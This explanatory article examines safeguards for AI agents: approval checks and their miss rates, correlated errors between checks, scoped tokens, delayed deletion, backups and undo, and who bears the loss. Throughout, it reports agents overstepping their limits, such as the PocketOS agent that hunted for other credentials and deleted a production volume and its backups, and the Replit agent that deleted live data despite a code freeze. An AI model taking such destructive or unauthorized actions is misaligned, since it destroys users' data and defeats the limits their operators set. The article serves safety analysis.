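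Some of the rules address mistakes that have already caused accidents. The check should block an agent that gets a login error and starts searching for other credentials, which is close to what the PocketOS agent did in Cursor. It should also stop an agent that can't find the job a user wants to cancel and picks the one with the most similar name. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar substitution when it deleted the wrong virtual machines at OpenAI. Anthropic says that, within the company, the check stopped Claude from deleting running training jobs that used hundreds of processors.

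In March, Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. In the test on 52 real overeager actions, it missed 17%, or about 9. An employee had denied each of the 52 at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

Nine misses in 52 cases are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any true miss rate from roughly 9% to 30%. At a true rate of 9.4%, the check would miss about 5 of the 52 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of such counts) of 2.1, so nine misses would be about two standard deviations above average. At 30%, the average would be about 16 and the standard deviation 3.3, so nine would be about two standard deviations below.

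The 11% miss rate in August falls within this range, so the two tests don't show that the check improved. The March test used mistakes that Claude had made, including any that are hard for another Claude model to recognize, while the August test used planted dangerous commands. The March test was smaller, but it comes closer to measuring how often the check misses an agent's real mistakes, which is what an operator needs to know.

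Anthropic could have made the check stricter by using its fast first stage alone. That stage missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first flags, which reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. For the firm with 10,000 actions a day, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 a day, compared with 40 for both stages together.

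Even 40 false alarms a day would far outnumber the real failures. If the firm's agents attempted one harmful action a day, a human who reviewed everything the check blocked would find about one harmful request in 50. That is much better than 1 in 10,000, but the reviewer could still learn to expect false alarms.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar system in Codex, where a separate reviewer agent decides whether the main agent may go beyond its sandbox. OpenAI reported that the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests in internal use. This rate shows how rarely the reviewer interrupts work, but not how well it stops bad actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

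A check's miss rate also depends heavily on the test cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that auto mode had an 81% miss rate on 128 deliberately ambiguous operations scenarios. They don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic tested a different workload.

### How growth erodes the benefit

A check that misses 11% of harmful actions cuts failures to about a ninth, but the number of failures also depends on how much work the agents do.

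If the number of actions doubled every month, agents that now attempt one harmful action a day would attempt eight a day after three months. The check would miss 11% of them, or about 0.9 a day. After 3.2 months (log₂ 9.1), failures would be back to one a day, the rate without the check today. To hold failures steady after that, the miss rate or the agents' own failure rate would have to halve every month.

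Monthly doubling is fast. If a firm's use doubled once a year, its failures would take more than three years to return to their earlier number, instead of three months. The firm would also get nine times as much work done per failure, however quickly its use grew. A customer who runs the same number of tasks as before keeps the full reduction in failures, but a hosting company that serves a rapidly growing number of agents may soon receive as many calls about lost data as it did before.

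Removing prompts can increase how much work agents do. Anthropic reports that Teams and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). If their agents' actions grew by the same proportion, the increase would offset only a small part of a ninefold reduction in failures.

### Whether a second check adds protection

Suppose an operator adds a second check that also misses 11% of harmful actions. If the two checks' errors are independent, both will miss 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.2%, and there will be about 83 times fewer failures than with no checks. At monthly doubling, failures would take more than six months to return to the level without checks. But if the second check misses exactly the same actions as the first, it won't stop any additional harmful actions.

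The errors can overlap even if neither check influences the other, because some harmful actions are harder to recognize. Let θ be the probability that a check misses a particular harmful action, and let m be the average of θ over all such actions. If two similar checks decide separately on each action, the probability that both miss is the average of θ²:

P(both miss) = m² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between actions. It is zero only if every harmful action is equally hard to catch.

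Suppose nine-tenths of cases are obvious, and each check misses 2% of those and 92% of the rest. Each check then misses 11% overall. Together they miss 8.5%, about seven times the 1.2% that multiplying their miss rates would give. The second check would add less than two weeks of protection at monthly doubling.

The 1986 experiment on separately written programs showed how large this effect can be. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

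Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the rates the researchers measured, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied one another, but some had made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were difficult. For example, more than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways that three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single small application. They concluded that using several versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never helps. Some proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to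 the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

Language models also tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying the second check from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that the two checks will fail independently.

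*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions, or about one in 60. If each model were wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be wrong on only about one question in 33,000. Judging a proposed command is a different task from answering a legal question, so the models' errors may not overlap to the same degree.

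Humans and automatic checks can share blind spots too. The totals in Anthropic's test give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands, and adding a typical tester would have caught only 6 of them. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, a typical tester would have caught about 16. The number was probably lower because some commands looked harmless to both.

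Operators could also have several models check each action and block it if any one of them flags it. This works better than a majority vote when at least one model usually flags the dangerous action, but each added model can add false alarms. Two checks that each wrongly block 0.4% of ordinary actions could together wrongly block up to 0.8%.

A second check is more useful if it has information the first lacks. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard cleanup command that deletes only temporary files in one project but source code and version history in another. The effect depends on a file in the project, so a check that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart, and having another model read the same command won't fix this.

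One system runs each command in an isolated container first and keeps the changes only if a model approves the observed effects. On harmless commands from one set of tests, the model wrongly blocked 62% when it was given only the conversation and the command, but 1% when it was also given the effects. It also prevented more of the harm on the dangerous versions of those tasks when it was given the effects.

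This method can't show what a command does to a remote system unless the command reaches it. At PocketOS, a trial run with the network disconnected would have shown an attempted request to Railway, but not that the request would delete the customer's database.

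## Whether damage can be confined or undone

An operator can reduce the expected loss from an agent by making its failures rarer or less damaging. Limiting the damage works even if nobody knows how often the agent fails. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If one failure can cost $2 million, the expected loss at that rate would be $600 per action. A cap of $500 per failure, enforced outside the agent, would reduce it to 15 cents.

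The operator still has to make sure that the cap holds, but an enforced limit is easier to verify than an agent's behavior.

### Access limited to the task

A hosting company's server normally uses the access token in a request to decide what to allow. If the token covers only one task, an agent that tries to use it for something else gets an error.

Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access at Railway. An account token covers everything in the customer's account, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or one environment within it. The fourth kind, OAuth, lets a user grant specific permissions to another company's app.

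As he describes them, the three kinds of token restrict where an agent can act more than they restrict what it can do there. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the production system, even a token limited to production might have allowed the agent to delete the production volume. A token that only allowed changes to domains would have prevented the loss.

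The short-lived tokens in Railway's connection for agents are another safeguard, because a token forgotten in a file soon stops working. The user also logs in through a browser, so no token stays on the computer.

Limits on tokens don't restrict what an agent can do on the user's own machine. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, points out that a coding agent started from a developer's command line has all of that developer's permissions. Running the agent in a sandbox or under a separate account removes most of them. But a sandbox that restricts only changes to files may leave passwords readable, a problem Gadget Hacks raises about Codex on Windows. Such a sandbox would not have stopped the PocketOS agent from finding the token, although blocking the agent's network access would have stopped the request to Railway.

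### Separate test and live systems

An agent working on a test copy can't damage live data if the two systems have separate databases and separate credentials. Replit's setup lacked separate databases. According to a review by SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the preview and development versions of his project used "the same single database", which he had not expected. The agent deleted live data despite eleven warnings from Lemkin in capital letters. With a separate database, the same commands would have deleted only test data.

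PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent's token also worked in production. Keeping production in a different account, with no production credentials on the developer's machine, would have prevented the loss.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the server marks data as deleted and hides it, but waits before erasing it. The user can cancel the deletion during the delay. The server doesn't need to detect whether the request was a mistake, so the delay works equally well against human and AI errors.

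The delay has to cover every way of deleting the data. Railway's 48-hour recovery window did not cover deletions through the API, and Railway knew this before the PocketOS accident. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April 2026, another Railway customer lost a database volume, and a Railway employee confirmed the gap in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*.

In a separate article about Railway's software, Abdelwahab describes a function that can delete a volume immediately or after a delay. If certain details are missing from the request, such as the user's identity, the function deletes the volume immediately. A safer design would delay the deletion in those cases. Abdelwahab does not establish that the PocketOS request used this function.

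Somebody also has to notice the loss in time. Nobody could overlook a missing production database for 48 hours, but a folder of old tax records might go unmissed for months. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't help if an agent erases or overwrites the records inside a volume.

### Backups beyond the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. One agent's credentials allowed it to delete the backups on PocketOS's volume, and those of the agent in the September 2026 accident allowed it to delete the version history. Each agent deleted these copies along with the live data.

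A firm that backs up its database every hour can still lose up to an hour of work, plus the time it takes to restore the backup. Some databases also keep a log of every change, which lets an operator restore them to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the accident. Replit offers this kind of restore for production databases.

Copying data continuously to a second location helps if a building burns down, but an unwanted deletion can spread to the copy. In 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that copies in another Google region did not save the data, but a backup with a different company did.

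According to a later note on that article, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account on 20 May 2026, which took Railway offline. Railway's customers could not have relied on a 48-hour undo button during the outage. A firm that must not lose its data should keep a copy with a second company and practice restoring it.

### Limits, stages and second approvals

Spending and rate limits cap the damage from repeated errors. If an agent can issue refunds of up to $50, can make 20 an hour, and someone will notice a problem within three hours, the most it can lose is:

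$50 × 20 × 3 = $3,000

The limit has to stop the action automatically, unlike Knight Capital's limit, which was not connected to its trading system. It also has to cover the whole fleet, because with a separate limit for each of 50 agents, the same calculation gives $150,000.

Staged rollout limits how many people a new fault can affect. A company might give a new agent to 1% of its customers and wait a week before expanding. This works best for faults that appear quickly and repeat. An error that happens once in a million actions would probably not appear in the first week. Staged rollout also gives the customers in the first group no extra protection.

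An operator can require a second person's approval for the few actions that could ruin a firm. The server has to enforce this rule so that the agent can't complete the action by itself. According to a newsletter from the company TinyFish, the cloud agent of GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, can't by default mark its own proposed changes as ready or merge them into the main code. The newsletter also reports that an Australian government standard for agents calls for human intervention specifically around irreversible actions.

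### What would have helped PocketOS and Replit

The table estimates how each measure would have changed the two best-known accidents, if it had been the only addition.

| Measure | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Token or login limited to the task | Prevented it, if the token could not delete volumes | Prevented it, if the login was read-only during the freeze |
| Separate test and live systems | No effect, because staging existed but the token reached production | Prevented the loss of live data |
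| Delayed deletion of volumes | Shortened the outage | Probably no effect, because the agent ran database commands |
| Backup out of the agent's reach | Shortened the outage, with recent changes lost | Little effect, because rollback already worked |
| Spending or rate limit | No effect, because one request was enough | Probably no effect |
| Staged rollout | No effect | No effect |
| Second person's approval | Prevented it, if the approver noticed that the volume was live | Prevented it, if the approver enforced the freeze |

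The Replit column is less certain because Lemkin never published the full sequence of commands. Still, the two accidents needed different fixes. Replit's later separation of databases would not have saved PocketOS's data, and Railway's delay before deleting volumes would probably not have saved Lemkin's records.

### What the companies changed

Replit made its separate development database the default for new apps, first as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Users can test changes to a database's structure without touching live data. Fortune (2025) reported that Masad also announced better rollback and a "planning-only" mode for discussing a project with the agent without risking its code. That mode comes closer to the freeze Lemkin wanted, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

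Replit now documents more clearly what a user can recover. When a user returns to an earlier checkpoint, Replit restores the development database along with the code. It also offers scheduled backups on its Core, Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans.

Railway added its 48-hour delay to the API and also began delaying the deletion of backups. These changes make an accident like PocketOS's much easier to reverse, but no less likely. Abdelwahab promised only to take another look at how customers choose a token. Railway also lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members, but the two restrictions he lists concern public network access, not deletion. In the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer, sungkhum, asked about Railway's plans, and others were still asking for keys with narrower permissions.

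OpenAI concentrated on the agent and the software around it. It announced new instructions and safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Decoder, reports that Codex also now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, and that users can no longer turn on full access by accident. If that account is accurate, the check addresses the $HOME error directly, because working out the target's real location would show that it was the user's personal folder.

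None of the three companies has published accident rates from before and after its changes, so the argument for the changes is based on how they work.

### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls in the sample. This suggests that operators could apply the strictest measures to a small share of an agent's work.

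Anthropic drew the calls at random from customers using its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. For each call, Claude read the available context, including the standing instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether the action could be undone. Anthropic checked the method against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the customers' records.

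With a sample this large, chance variation is only about 0.02 percentage points either way. Errors in Claude's judgments matter far more. If Claude wrongly labeled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, those errors would make up more than 60% of the actions reported as irreversible. If it missed half of the irreversible actions, their true share would be 1.6%.

Claude also couldn't tell whether an action was in a live system or a test. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version history makes many changes easy to reverse, so the share of irreversible calls could be higher in finance or medicine. The study also looked at calls one at a time, so it could miss harm that only a combination of steps makes irreversible. Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists, and so is deleting an old backup while the file exists, but an agent that does both has destroyed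 the data.

### Agents that can undo their work

An agent could reverse its own mistakes if the software around it saved enough information. GoEx, a prototype that Patil, Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024, was an early attempt at this. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to judge the command beforehand. GoEx therefore carries out the action and lets the user keep or undo it.

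How GoEx undoes an action depends on the kind of action. For files, it uses version control. For databases, it can hold changes in a transaction, a group of changes that the database either accepts or discards as a whole. For online services, it uses a language model to write a second request that reverses the first, such as deleting a calendar entry that the agent created. If an action can't be reversed, GoEx limits the agent's permissions instead. The paper mainly describes a design and does not show how often such a system would prevent losses in real use.

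In 2025, Chen, Pan and colleagues introduced Stratus, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems. Stratus treats each attempted repair as a transaction. If a repair leaves the system worse off, Stratus undoes it and tries something else. On two sets of simulated cloud faults, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Undo therefore made the agents more useful as well as safer, because they could try a repair without being stuck with the result. The tests measured successful repairs but not the rate of permanent data loss.

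Undo can fail for the same reason as the original action, because an agent that is wrong about what a command will affect may also be wrong about what to save. In the September 2026 accident, a snapshot of the whole disk would have included the live files that the cleanup script reached through links, but a snapshot of the test copy alone would have missed them. Likewise, an agent that misreads a file path may write a reverse command with the same mistake. Automatic snapshots that cover more than the agent expects to change are therefore safer than reversals the agent plans itself.

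### What nobody can undo

No command can reverse some kinds of harm, including lost payments, injuries to patients, and the disclosure of private data. If an agent emails a customer's medical record to a stranger, deleting the company's copy won't make the stranger forget the contents.

Even when a system can restore its own records exactly, other people may have acted in the meantime. PocketOS's customers spent Saturday rebuilding bookings by hand. A database restored to its Friday state would lack any changes they made on Saturday, so someone would have to merge the two versions and resolve any conflicts. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more of these actions accumulate, and reversing the mistake may then cause new errors.

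For actions like these, an operator can sometimes add a delay during which the action can still be cancelled. An email program can wait a minute before sending, and a bank can hold a large transfer overnight. A delay is less acceptable when a patient urgently needs a drug.

### Limits that users switch off

A limit reduces damage only while it is on. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that until April 2026, Codex users had to choose between a default mode with frequent approval requests and full access with little oversight. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reported turning on full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running scripts, and then losing about 240 GB of data from their drive. The report is unverified, but the user's reason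 for removing the limit is believable.

Users also check fewer actions in advance as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that many were still watching. Anthropic argues on this basis against rules that would require human approval of every action. Watching works well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but it is less likely to stop something like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

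Operators can make limits less tempting to remove by fitting them to the work. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a setting that lets the agent edit files inside the project but requires approval for edits outside it. Another option, with the short name "yolo", removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI labels it "not recommended".

An employer can set limits on an agent that individual users can't override, as OpenAI does for its own employees' use of Codex. This protects the company if an impatient engineer tries to loosen the limits, but if the limits block too much legitimate work, employees may do that work with another tool. A freelance developer has no administrator to set such limits.

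### Who bears the loss

When these measures fail, the customer usually bears the loss. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, according to NDTV. A refund returns what a customer spent on the service, which may be far less than the value of the lost data.

Standard contracts have similar limits. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms set the same cap but counted only the previous six months of payments. A customer paying $200 a month could claim at most $2,400 from OpenAI or $1,200 from Anthropic, even for a $2 million loss, unless the law in their country overrode the cap. Large companies can negotiate better terms, but small firms usually have to accept the standard ones.

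Insurance may not cover the loss. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that uses the broadest version can refuse claims for injury or property damage arising from generative AI. The exclusion may make little difference for a deleted database, because standard general liability policies already don't count electronic data as tangible property. A firm would more likely need cyber or professional liability insurance, and would have to check that the policy covers accidents caused by its own software as well as attacks.

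Some insurers have instead treated AI failures as a new market. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian startup, began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. These insurers have as much trouble as operators in estimating how often an agent will fail, but they can cap what they pay and refuse to cover customers whose agents can delete the backups.
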